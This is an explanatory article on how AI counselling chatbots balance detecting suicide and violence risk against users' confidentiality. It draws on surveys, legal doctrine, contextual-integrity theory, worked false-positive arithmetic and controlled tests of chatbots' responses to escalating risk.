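# Crisis Detection and Confidentiality in AI Counselling Systems

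## What AI counselling, confidentiality and crisis detection are

An AI counselling system is any chatbot that people use for emotional or psychological support, whether or not its maker intended that use. Crisis detection is the automated recognition of signs in a user's messages that they may seriously harm themselves or someone else. Confidentiality is the expectation, and in some professions the duty, that what a person says to get help will not be shared or used for another purpose without their consent, except in defined circumstances. The two aims conflict because software has to process a conversation to detect danger in it, and getting outside help requires telling someone outside the conversation.

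Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been thinking about killing himself, which he has not told his wife or his doctor. On one service, the chatbot replies sympathetically with the number of a crisis line, the exchange stays on a server, and perhaps nobody learns of it. On another, a second program scores his message for risk, an employee reads it, and someone calls a relative or the police. Either company may also keep the text for years, train a new model on it, or have to hand it to a court.

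Some users consider these consequences before they type anything. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used AI for support. Their most common reason for using it (62.4%) was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About a fifth (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them looks after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and has nobody else to watch him if they are hospitalised. Since 71.3% of the sample were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, some people are probably telling a chatbot things they keep from a clinician they already see.

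### Kinds of system, and how many people use them

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general chatbots offered for any task, and a conversation about a spreadsheet can turn into one about despair. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a persona to befriend or confide in. Purpose-built therapy apps such as Wysa combine conversation with structured psychological exercises. Clinician-supervised tools reach patients through a clinic or hospital, and a professional can see some or all of what they write. This supervision raises a dispute about confidentiality. *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports a comment by Matthew DeCamp, a physician and ethicist at the University of Colorado, that some patients do not want their chatbot conversations shared with their care team, while the team would like to know about them.

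Most people who use chatbots for their mental health use general-purpose ones. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* puts the share at 66%, against 29% for specialised platforms. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) gives a similar figure, 69%, for young people seeking support. Any safeguards in therapy apps therefore cover only a minority of these conversations.

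Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support differ widely, mostly because the surveys asked different questions of different groups. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the emotional support figure at one in five for adults under 30. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 33% of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction over a year, with 4% doing so daily. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental-health concerns at least once in a typical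 week. A survey across 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos put the figure above 60% (Euronews, 2026). Pew's 10%, or more than 25 million people, is the safest estimate for US adults as a whole, because Ueda's sample came from a commercial online panel and included nobody over 49.

Young Americans' use of chatbots for emotional support is growing fast. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, which RAND ran in November 2025. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. RAND estimates that this is about 8.2 million people, roughly as many as had counselling from a professional. Of those users, 63% had told nobody about it.

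OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate alongside a figure of 800 million weekly users, which implies about 1.2 million people. In Ueda's sample, respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI systems, after adjustment for age, income, symptoms and other factors.

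Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis. A third had feared judgment from the people around them, and about as many had no professional or peer to turn to at that moment. Only four said that active suicidal thoughts led them to the chatbot. Most wrote of a quarrel, a bereavement, a worsening illness or a general sense of being overwhelmed, so a crisis detection system has to distinguish danger from much more common kinds of distress.

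### Confidentiality and the words people confuse with it

A user who calls a chatbot "private" may mean any of several things, and having one of them does not bring the others.

Privacy is the broadest term. It covers who gets information about a person, including information the person never gave anyone. Juliet Edgcomb, a psychiatrist at UCLA, pointed out to Kusterbeck that digital tools can infer mental states from patterns of behaviour. Such an inference affects a person's privacy even if they have confided in no one. Confidentiality begins only when someone tells another party something for a purpose, and it binds the recipient.

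Anonymity means that nobody can connect the words with the person who wrote them. A user could write without an account or a name and still lack confidentiality, because the company's staff could read the text. Anonymity would also make the user hard to help in an emergency, since nobody would know where to send an ambulance. Data security keeps out people the company has not authorised, but it does not stop the company from sharing the data itself. Hepburn recounts in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that the US Federal Trade Commission charged BetterHelp and Cerebral, two platforms for remote mental-health care, with sharing users' health information with third parties such as Facebook and Snapchat, and that both companies settled.

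Legal privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a patient keep what was said in therapy out of court. The US Supreme Court recognised it for the federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). That decision covers licensed psychotherapists and social workers, not chatbots.

### How therapists handle dangerous disclosures

Human therapists have faced the conflict for decades. They must keep what clients tell them confidential, with exceptions that they normally explain before treatment begins. These exceptions vary by place but usually include suspected child abuse and serious danger to the client or someone else. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, for instance, lets psychologists disclose confidential information without consent, where the law allows it, to protect the client or others from harm.

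When a client mentions suicide, the therapist asks further questions and may work out a safety plan with the client. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes this plan as a written list of warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people and emergency contacts. The therapist breaks confidentiality only when these steps look insufficient.

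American law on patients who endanger other people grew out of one case, which *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) retells. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed confinement and notified the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued. On rehearing, the California Supreme Court held that once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone they could reasonably identify, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit but do not require therapists to act, and four have no such rule.

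The HIPAA Privacy Rule is the federal rule on how American health providers and insurers handle patients' information. It allows a provider to disclose information without consent if the provider believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the health or safety of a person or the public. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, which can include the person threatened. HIPAA permits such a disclosure but does not require it, so any duty to disclose comes from state law of the *Tarasoff* type.

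This arrangement does not cover most AI companies. The maker of a general chatbot has no clinical licence, is not ordinarily a health provider under HIPAA and owes its users no professional duty of confidentiality, though its privacy policy and a growing number of statutes bind it in other ways. A therapy app that works on behalf of a clinic can be in a different position. Saltz and Leibowicz conclude that current systems lack protections equivalent to HIPAA's, and that users disclose intimate information without clearly knowing how long companies keep it or what they do with it. Chatbots can add to the confusion by promising confidentiality, as some respondents reported in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues.

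Lior argues that because software companies work under weaker norms of confidentiality than therapists do, a duty to warn would breach less confidentiality, and courts could impose it more easily. Many privacy advocates would resist this conclusion. It is plausible as legal doctrine, but it leaves out what users expect. Someone who chose a chatbot for fear of hospital admission will care little that the company never had a formal duty to keep his conversations confidential. Lior also concedes that a therapist treats a limited number of patients while a company holds the conversations of millions, so a broad duty could push the company towards surveillance of all of them.

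### What clinicians mean by risk

Whether an exception applies depends on how serious and how near the danger is, which clinicians describe using specific terms. Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up, without thoughts of acting on it. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself. A plan adds some idea of how, when or where. Intent is the degree to which the person means to act, and it can be absent even when there is a plan. The further stages are preparation and the attempt itself. Clinicians can record a person's risk in a consistent way using the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured set of questions.

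Clinicians consider self-injury without any wish to die a separate category, although it often occurs alongside suicidal thoughts and predicts later attempts. Imminence is the judgement that the person is likely to act within hours or days. There is no agreed cutoff in hours, which is awkward because both HIPAA's exception and many company policies depend on whether a risk is imminent.

A person's risk level can change quickly, so a system cannot assess it once and rely on the stored result. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation, and do not go through the levels in order. For this reason, some clinicians doubt that anyone should assign risk levels at all. Someone labelled "low risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced. An institution may also intervene after a person labelled "high risk" has calmed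 down, and the intervention itself may harm them. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best single predictor is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no record of it.

### Five stages a message can pass

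The man's message passes through up to five stages before it reaches anyone who might act on it, and who knows about it can change at each stage.

In the first stage, the user talks with the chatbot, and no other person has read the conversation yet. The chatbot's reply may include a crisis line's number, and the company's servers usually keep a copy of the exchange. If the product has a memory feature, details can carry over into later sessions.

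Detection may run at the same time. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores what he wrote, and the system flags the conversation if the score passes a set threshold. The classifier can score one message, the whole conversation, several sessions together or everything on the account. Detecting escalating risk, which shows more in a pattern than in any one remark, requires the wider spans, so the company must keep and link more of what he has said. A flag may only put a banner with crisis resources on his screen, but it also creates new information about him, because the company now holds a record that he may be suicidal, which he may never have said explicitly.

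In human review, company staff or clinicians read a flagged conversation and judge whether the software was right to flag it. They can dismiss a mistaken flag, such as one on a novelist's draft or a student's essay, before it goes further, but by then a stranger has read that user's conversation.

Detection may lead to an alert or a referral. An alert goes to a parent, a chosen contact, a clinician, a crisis service or emergency medical help so that they can support the person. A referral is a report that the company makes on its own initiative to the police or another state authority. The distinction matters a lot to the person concerned, but it can disappear in practice because in many places a call to the emergency services about a suicidal person brings the police. People who have been through such interventions told Saltz and Leibowicz that the experience can be fraught, especially for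 minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines altogether because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

Later use covers anything done with the record afterwards, including storage, research, training new models, advertising and responding to a court's demand for it. It does not depend on the stages in between, so a message that no classifier flagged can still end up in a training set.

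Detection and review can each fail in two ways: a miss, where the system does not flag a user at real risk, and a false alarm, where it flags a user who is not at risk. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk users that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of users not at risk that it does not flag. For any detector, lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but increases false alarms.

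## Why detection needs the conversation, and how false alarms arise

A single message often contains too little information for a system to detect a crisis. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) illustrates this with a test conversation written with help from three community mental health support workers in London. Over 21 messages, a young person asks a chatbot for everyday help, such as a reply to a friend called Sarah or a meal to make from pasta and an egg. Every fifth message, starting with the first, also contains a passing remark. The five remarks concern withdrawing from other people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and bad sleep ("sorry slow, not sleeping well"). None of these remarks is alarming by itself, but two of the support workers, judging independently, expected the chatbot to suggest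 by the end that the user might want support.

Suppose this user comes back eight days later and, in a new conversation, asks for help with an advert to find their dog a new home. Two days after that, they ask how to put the household bills in a flatmate's name. This person has stopped seeing friends and is barely eating or sleeping, so they may be settling their affairs before a suicide, although someone about to move abroad might make the same two requests. A clinician who knew the whole sequence would ask them directly about suicide, but a program that scored each message separately would flag nothing.

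Practitioners already judge signs together. Peart and colleagues recount that an expert group of the American Association of Suicidology distinguished acute warning signs, such as threatening suicide, from broader ones, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. Acute signs call for immediate help, while broader ones call for contacting a mental health professional. British workers who assess domestic abuse count the positive answers on a checklist and normally refer a case to a multi-agency conference if there are 14 or more. In six domestic homicide reviews that the Home Office examined, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

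These reviews start from a death, and hindsight makes a pattern look clearer than it was at the time. They also do not show whether software can detect the pattern, and most of the chatbots that Peart and colleagues tested responded much more weakly when the remarks were scattered. Still, a detector cannot connect earlier remarks if it has no access to them. Wider context can also prevent false alarms, for example by showing that a violent paragraph follows forty pages of a detective novel.

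### What each wider view requires

The table sets out what a detector needs at each level, from one message up to records held outside the chatbot.

| Unit of analysis | What the system must read | What it must keep | What it must link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The latest message | Nothing once it has scored the message | Nothing |
| Conversation | Every message so far | The transcript until the conversation ends | The messages of one session |
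| Several conversations | The current conversation and earlier ones, or notes on them | Transcripts or notes, for days or months | A stable identifier for the user |
| Account | All conversations, plus saved memories, times of use and earlier flags | A long-term history | The account, which often carries a name, an email address or a payment card |
| Outside signals | Health records, reports from relatives or other data from elsewhere | Copies of those records, or the results of matching them | A real identity that both sources share |

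Scoring a message or a conversation requires little extra information, because the model already reads the conversation so far to reply. Scoring across several conversations is a larger step, because the company has to keep information about a user's state of mind after the user has left. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was researching how to respond properly when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

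Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a solution called safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT responds to the user in later conversations.

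A narrow note exposes much less than a stored transcript, but it would probably miss the user in the example of the dog. The system has to decide what to write down at the end of the first conversation, when it has only a few remarks about sleep and appetite. Those remarks look serious only after the later requests. To catch this user, the company would have to keep such mild remarks from everyone who makes them, most of whom are only tired. OpenAI restricts its notes to rare, high-risk situations, which protects the tired users but means that some gradual cases will go unnoticed.

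Even a full account seldom includes the earlier suicide attempts and self-harm that clinicians look for. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most chatbots lack a safe way to ask for a user's medical history that would comply with American health privacy law. A company could get this history from an outside source, such as a hospital, but it would then need to know the user's exact identity. People who chose a chatbot to stay anonymous would lose that anonymity.

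Even a single conversation can reveal more than the user intends. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, took 240 profiles from a US national health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about their mental health, with instructions to treat personal details as private by default. A separate model then read only the conversation and tried to reconstruct 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and severity of depression. It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental-health attribute. Exposure was not noticeably higher in long conversations or among very distressed users. The simulated users had whole profiles in their instructions, so they may have disclosed things that a real person would not, but the total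 volume of disclosure was comparable to that in real counselling transcripts.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps describe precisely what changes when a company uses a conversation to detect risk. People share information in a particular setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a friendship, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises the theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. This applies whether or not the information was secret.

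Five elements describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it moves, such as consent or a legal requirement. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's health. The doctor is the sender, the stranger is the recipient, and the patient is the subject. The information is medical, and the transmission principle is medical confidentiality, which the doctor has broken.

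In the example above, the user with the dog is both sender and subject. Sarah is also a subject, since the user has written about her, and she has not agreed to any of this. The recipient is a company's model, and the user presumably expects it to use the messages to reply. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) argues that changing any one element creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. When a classifier scores the messages, the purpose changes from answering to looking for danger. In human review, the recipient becomes a person. If the company refers the user to the police, the recipient is the state, and account details may go along with the text. If it alerts the user's sister, the recipient is someone who could help but may also be the person the user did not want to worry.

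A new flow of information may still be justified. In Nissenbaum's procedure, as Register and colleagues describe it, one first identifies which norms a new practice breaks, then weighs how this affects the purposes of the setting, such as a patient's wellbeing, and wider goods such as public safety. A breach of confidentiality that saves a life can pass this test.

The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors because conversations with AI have no settled norms yet. Cheon and colleagues therefore choose a baseline in which a company may use a conversation only to respond to it and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice, not one based on observing users. Starting from the norms of therapy would give a different answer, because therapists' confidentiality already has an exception for serious danger. Evidence about users' own expectations is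 limited. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a study by Tran and colleagues in which 300 ChatGPT users judged hypothetical flows of information. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the trustworthiness of the recipient did. This complicates crisis detection, because anonymity makes it harder to send help.

### Does it matter if only a machine reads it?

Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, argue that machine reading does not by itself breach privacy. In their view, people want privacy mainly because they care how others see them, and so want to choose what each person learns about them. Being watched by a neighbour threatens this interest because the neighbour, unlike the neighbour's cat, can attach meaning to what they see. They argue that an AI system is more like the cat. If it gathers information that no person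 ever looks at, it creates a risk to privacy but does not yet violate it.

This is attractive for counselling. Register and colleagues point out that if AI systems cannot understand what they receive, and companies keep the data secure, a chatbot could offer "accessless" therapy, in which the patient confides and nobody finds out. No human therapist can offer that. But Register and colleagues are less sure than Elliott and Soifer about the comparison with a cat. They distinguish weak access, where a system merely acquires information, from strong access, where an observer perceives or understands it. If understanding meaning is enough for strong access, they think AI systems may be capable of it fairly soon, even without consciousness. Elliott and Soifer published in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and had mainly mass data-gathering in mind. The comparison with a cat is much less persuasive for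 a system that can hold a conversation about personal matters, such as the user's marriage.

Elliott and Soifer also do not claim that machine reading is harmless. They separate privacy from "security interests", a person's interest in avoiding harm from the use of their information. A program can lower someone's credit rating, and so prevent them from getting a mortgage, without any person reading their information. A risk score could likewise cause a chatbot to refuse a novelist's request or lock an account. A crisis detection system that can send alerts is also partly meant to bring some conversations to a person's attention. Their argument may hold for users whom the system never flags, but it is much less reassuring for those flagged by mistake.

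The opposite position is that any reuse of a conversation for risk scoring changes the terms on which the user spoke. Under contextual integrity, this is correct if the user spoke only to get an answer. But a chatbot has to notice that someone sounds desperate in order to answer them well, so some recognition of risk belongs to the original purpose. Therapists also listen for danger, and clients do not usually feel that this breaks a promise if the therapist explained the exceptions to confidentiality beforehand. Cheon and colleagues accept detection and human review to prevent abuse if the company discloses their scope and standards. They reserve their strictest conditions, a set of eight criteria, for referral to the police.

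The most defensible line is probably between using a message to shape the reply and creating a lasting record that the user may be suicidal. The record can reach people the user never considered, and it can last longer than the mood in which they wrote. Scanning a message and discarding the score is a much smaller change, though users have to trust that the company discards it.

Register and colleagues apply the theory to an AI therapist that may report a client who seems dangerous. If it reports more readily than a human therapist would, it breaks confidentiality needlessly and damages trust. If it reports too rarely, it may fail to warn someone whom a human would have warned. They add that even when the system makes no mistake in a particular case, clients may say less because its workings are opaque and they may be unable to tell how sensitive it is. They do not say how sensitive the system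 should be, which depends on how many of its alarms would be false and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged users who are truly at risk. It depends on the detector's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and also on the prevalence (p), which is the share of all users who are at risk:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

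The numerator is the proportion of all users who are at risk and get a flag. The denominator is that proportion plus the proportion of all users who get a flag but are not at risk.

If 0.15% of a service's 1,000,000 users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. With 99% specificity, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 flagged users are at risk. The table also shows a more specific detector and a much rarer danger, possibly a planned attack on other people, that affects 10 of the million users.

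| Users at risk | Specificity | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | About 12% |
| 1,500 | 99.9% | 1,350 | About 1,000 | About 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 9 | About 10,000 | About 0.09% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9 | About 1,000 | About 0.9% |

This detector is rarely wrong about any given user, but most of its flags are wrong. Users who are not at risk outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Improving sensitivity would barely help, since catching all 1,500 at-risk users would raise the PPV only from 12% to 13%. Specificity matters far more, but for the rarer danger it would have to reach about 99.9991% for even half of the flags to be right.

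The share of false alarms also depends on whether a classifier scores messages or whole conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier scored messages one at a time with the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%, only about 4% of the messages it flagged would be true cases.

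Repeated screening also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a 1% chance each week of wrongly flagging a user who is never at risk, and its errors are independent, that user has a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year. In practice, the errors are concentrated among certain users. A crime writer may trigger the system every week while most people never do, so fewer users are flagged than if errors were independent, but some are flagged repeatedly.

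At ChatGPT's scale, having people check every flag would take thousands of staff. With 800 million weekly users, a detector with 99% specificity would produce roughly 9 million flags a week. If each took a reviewer five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 19,000 full-time staff, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people in no danger. At 99.9% specificity, it would need about 3,900.

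### Checking the prevalence figure

The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT's weekly users, and it is the best available figure for a general chatbot. It counts people who talk explicitly about suicidal plans or intent, but not those who give only indirect signs, like the user with the dog. It also doesn't measure how many of the people counted go on to make an attempt. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

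The figure also depends on some kind of detector, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives. A detector with a specificity of 99% would flag about 1.1% of all users, over seven times OpenAI's estimate. So OpenAI's measurement must either produce far fewer false positives or correct for them. The company does not publish enough detail to tell which.

### Predicting suicide is harder than recognising talk of it

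Recognising that someone is talking about suicide is much easier than predicting who will attempt it, which researchers have tried to do for decades. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies, which covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the algorithms used health records or official registries, so they had much of the history that chatbots lack. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and study design, and specificity from 91% to 95%. Positive predictive value ranged from 6% to 17%. Spittal and colleagues concluded that these algorithms are no better than traditional risk questionnaires, and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients should get treatment first.

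The meta-analysis also estimates how often a typical algorithm's flags would be right in different populations. The positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk. In the pooled results it was between 6.5 and 9.9. With a ratio of 10, a flag for suicide within a year would be right 0.1% of the time in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. Among people who had recently left hospital after self-harm, it would be right 17% of the time. A flag for repeated self-harm in that same group would be right 66% of the time. The detector in the worked example has a likelihood ratio of 90, at least nine times as high as the pooled results. A ratio that high may be attainable for recognising explicit talk of suicide, but nothing in the meta-analysis suggests that it is attainable for predicting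 suicide.

Individual studies sometimes report much better results, often because of how they chose their participants. A case-control study selects people who had the outcome and compares them with people who did not, often in equal numbers, which makes a rare outcome look common. Spittal and colleagues list a 2023 study by Edgcomb of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom had self-harmed, and its PPV was 90%. They also list a 2021 study by Coley that followed over 500,000 mental-health outpatients, 0.7% of whom harmed themselves. Its specificity was almost the same, at 92%, but its PPV was 4%. If Edgcomb's algorithm kept its accuracy among Coley's patients, its PPV would fall to about 7%.

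Another review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, was more favourable, judging that the algorithms predict well on average. It found an average PPV of 41% across 46 studies, though individual values ranged from 2% to 100%. It included studies that predict suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than suicides, whereas Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that measured only suicidal thoughts or relied on people's own reports. Their stricter outcomes are more relevant to a system that might call an ambulance.

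Clinicians have this problem too. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk, even though many had known risk factors such as earlier self-harm. This may partly be because staff failed to consider the signs together. But we should also expect a high percentage when the "low risk" group is very large, because a small risk to each person can still account for most of the deaths.

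Spittal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should offer every patient treated after self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare, rather than sorting patients by predicted risk. A chatbot could do something similar by responding supportively to anyone who mentions suicide, without predicting who will act. A supportive reply to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but mistakenly alerting someone outside the conversation could do more.

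### When an alert is worth sending

How likely must harm be before a system should act? Let q be the probability that this particular user will come to harm, given everything the system has read. An alert turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of q × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when:

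q > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act when the probability is above 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1%. A low PPV therefore doesn't prove that a system is badly designed. The first worked example had about 7.4 false flags for each true one, so acting on all of them makes sense if a miss is more than 7.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio for a missed suicide far higher. For the danger that affects ten users in a million, the ratio would have to exceed 1,100.

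The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. Showing a crisis line's number to someone who does not need it wastes a moment of their time, so the threshold can be very low. A needless call to a user's mother could do lasting damage to a relationship, and a needless police visit can be dangerous. A single threshold for all of these actions would be too high for showing the number or too low for sending police. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its safeguards sometimes failed because a classifier underestimated the severity of content, and that it was adjusting its thresholds. That is a reasonable response for blocking harmful content, but the same adjustment would need a stronger justification in a system that contacted relatives.

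People also tend to overestimate the harm from a miss, because they count all of it rather than only the part an alert would have prevented. Suppose a death is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for alerting would be 1% if an alert always prevented the death, but about 9% if it succeeded one time in ten. The threshold should be higher still if an alert sometimes makes an at-risk person worse, for example by leading to a frightening hospital admission.

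The rule also applies to each user separately, while the PPV is an average over everyone the system flags. An average of 12% may include a few users with a probability of 70% and thousands at 2%. When a company lowers its threshold, the users it adds come from the bottom of this range. It should therefore check how likely harm is among users just above the threshold, since that probability can be low even when the average is acceptable.

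### When monitoring keeps people away

The alert rule can work only if at-risk people talk to the chatbot. If people know that the chatbot may report them, some will not use it, and the system can neither comfort them nor detect that they are at risk. A simple model shows how many at-risk users a service can tolerate losing. Its numbers are invented, and it is meant to show which quantities matter.

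Suppose talking to the chatbot gives each at-risk user a benefit b, such as a lower chance of serious harm. With monitoring, the system detects a share s of the at-risk users who still come, and an alert gives each detected user an extra benefit e. Those who still come then gain b + se on average. If a share d of at-risk users stays away because of the monitoring, the average gain across the whole group is (1 − d) × (b + se), compared with b without monitoring. The two are equal when d = se / (b + se). If a larger share stays away, monitoring lowers the group's average benefit.

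Suppose the conversation cuts the chance of serious harm by two percentage points (b = 0.02) and the system detects 80% of at-risk users (s = 0.8). If an alert cuts the chance by a further five points (e = 0.05), monitoring is worthwhile as long as fewer than two thirds of at-risk users stay away. If an alert cuts it by only one more point (e = 0.01), that limit falls to 29%, so the benefit of alerts matters as much as the number of people they deter. If s is only 45%, the bottom of the range that Spittal and colleagues report for predicting suicide and self-harm, the two limits fall to 53% and 18%.

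The value of the conversation itself is an opposing consideration. The better a chatbot is at comforting people, the more its maker has to lose by frightening them off. Deterring at-risk users does no harm if talking to the chatbot does nothing for them, and it benefits them if talking to it is harmful.

The model leaves out harm from false alarms, which can reverse the result. At 99% specificity, the worked example produced 9,985 false flags for 1,500 at-risk users, or almost seven each. Suppose that every flag leads to an alert, and that each false alert does a tenth as much harm as a true one does good in the optimistic case (0.005 against 0.05). Monitoring then does more harm than good once 11% of at-risk users stay away, instead of 67%. If a true alert brings only one point of benefit (0.01), monitoring does more harm than good even if nobody stays away. Raising specificity to 99.9%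 brings the limit in the optimistic case back up to 61%. Human review would also help, but more people would read the conversations.

The model also has omissions that are harder to quantify. It treats all at-risk users alike, but those in the greatest danger may be the first to leave, especially if they have been through a forced admission before. Some who leave may go to a doctor or a friend, which would be a good outcome, and others to a chatbot with no safeguards. Users who were never at risk may also lose a source of comfort. Most importantly, the model assumes that people either speak openly or stay away. Someone who keeps using the chatbot but stops mentioning suicide counts as present, although the detector can no longer find them and they have lost much of what made talking worthwhile.

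## Controlled tests of how well AI recognises escalating risk

A system that reads and keeps more of what users write intrudes more on their privacy, so it ought to detect danger better to justify the intrusion. Researchers can measure any improvement by showing a model the same signs of risk with more or less of the surrounding conversation. They script the user's messages or have a second model play the user, which lets them control what the user discloses and puts nobody in danger. Most of these tests grade the chatbot's reply, so they indicate only indirectly how well a separate classifier would flag the same conversations.

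### From the latest message to the whole conversation

For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 conversations, each with five user messages. In eight of them, the user moves from vague distress to acute danger of suicide, openly in four and through hints and contradictions in four. The remaining four are controls, in which the user becomes very distressed but not suicidal. Three experts decided beforehand by which message a chatbot should have referred the user to real-world help.

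In July and August 2026, Liu and colleagues sent these messages to ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in three formats. In the first, the chatbot saw only the latest message. In the second, the messages arrived one at a time in an ordinary conversation, and the chatbot replied to each. The third was a combined prompt, which listed all the user's messages so far in a new chat and told the chatbot to consider them all. Two trained raters scored the 540 replies.

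| Outcome | Latest message only | Ordinary conversation | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed the user to suitable help in time | 10 of 24 (42%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Recognised the risk of suicide | 65% | 71% | 85% |
| Asked directly about suicide or safety | 48% | 56% | 73% |
| Wrongly saw a risk of suicide in a control | 12% | 18% | 22% |

The ordinary conversation contained every disclosure in the combined prompt, but it outperformed the latest message alone by only two cases in 24, which could easily be chance. The combined prompt, which put the disclosures side by side, made a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues cannot tell why, because that prompt also contained an explicit instruction and left out the chatbot's earlier replies, which may have set a reassuring tone that later replies kept to.

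The chatbots also directed users to suitable help sooner with the combined prompt. By the third message, which contained the first clinically meaningful sign of risk, they had done so in 11 of 24 cases with the combined prompt, but in only one of 24 with each of the other formats. Grading only the last reply would have missed most of this delay.

When the eight risky conversations ran as ordinary chats rather than as the combined prompt, Doubao acted in time in seven fewer of them and Gemini in three fewer, while ChatGPT acted in time in one more. Chatbots therefore do not inevitably lose track of earlier disclosures, although eight conversations per system is a very small sample.

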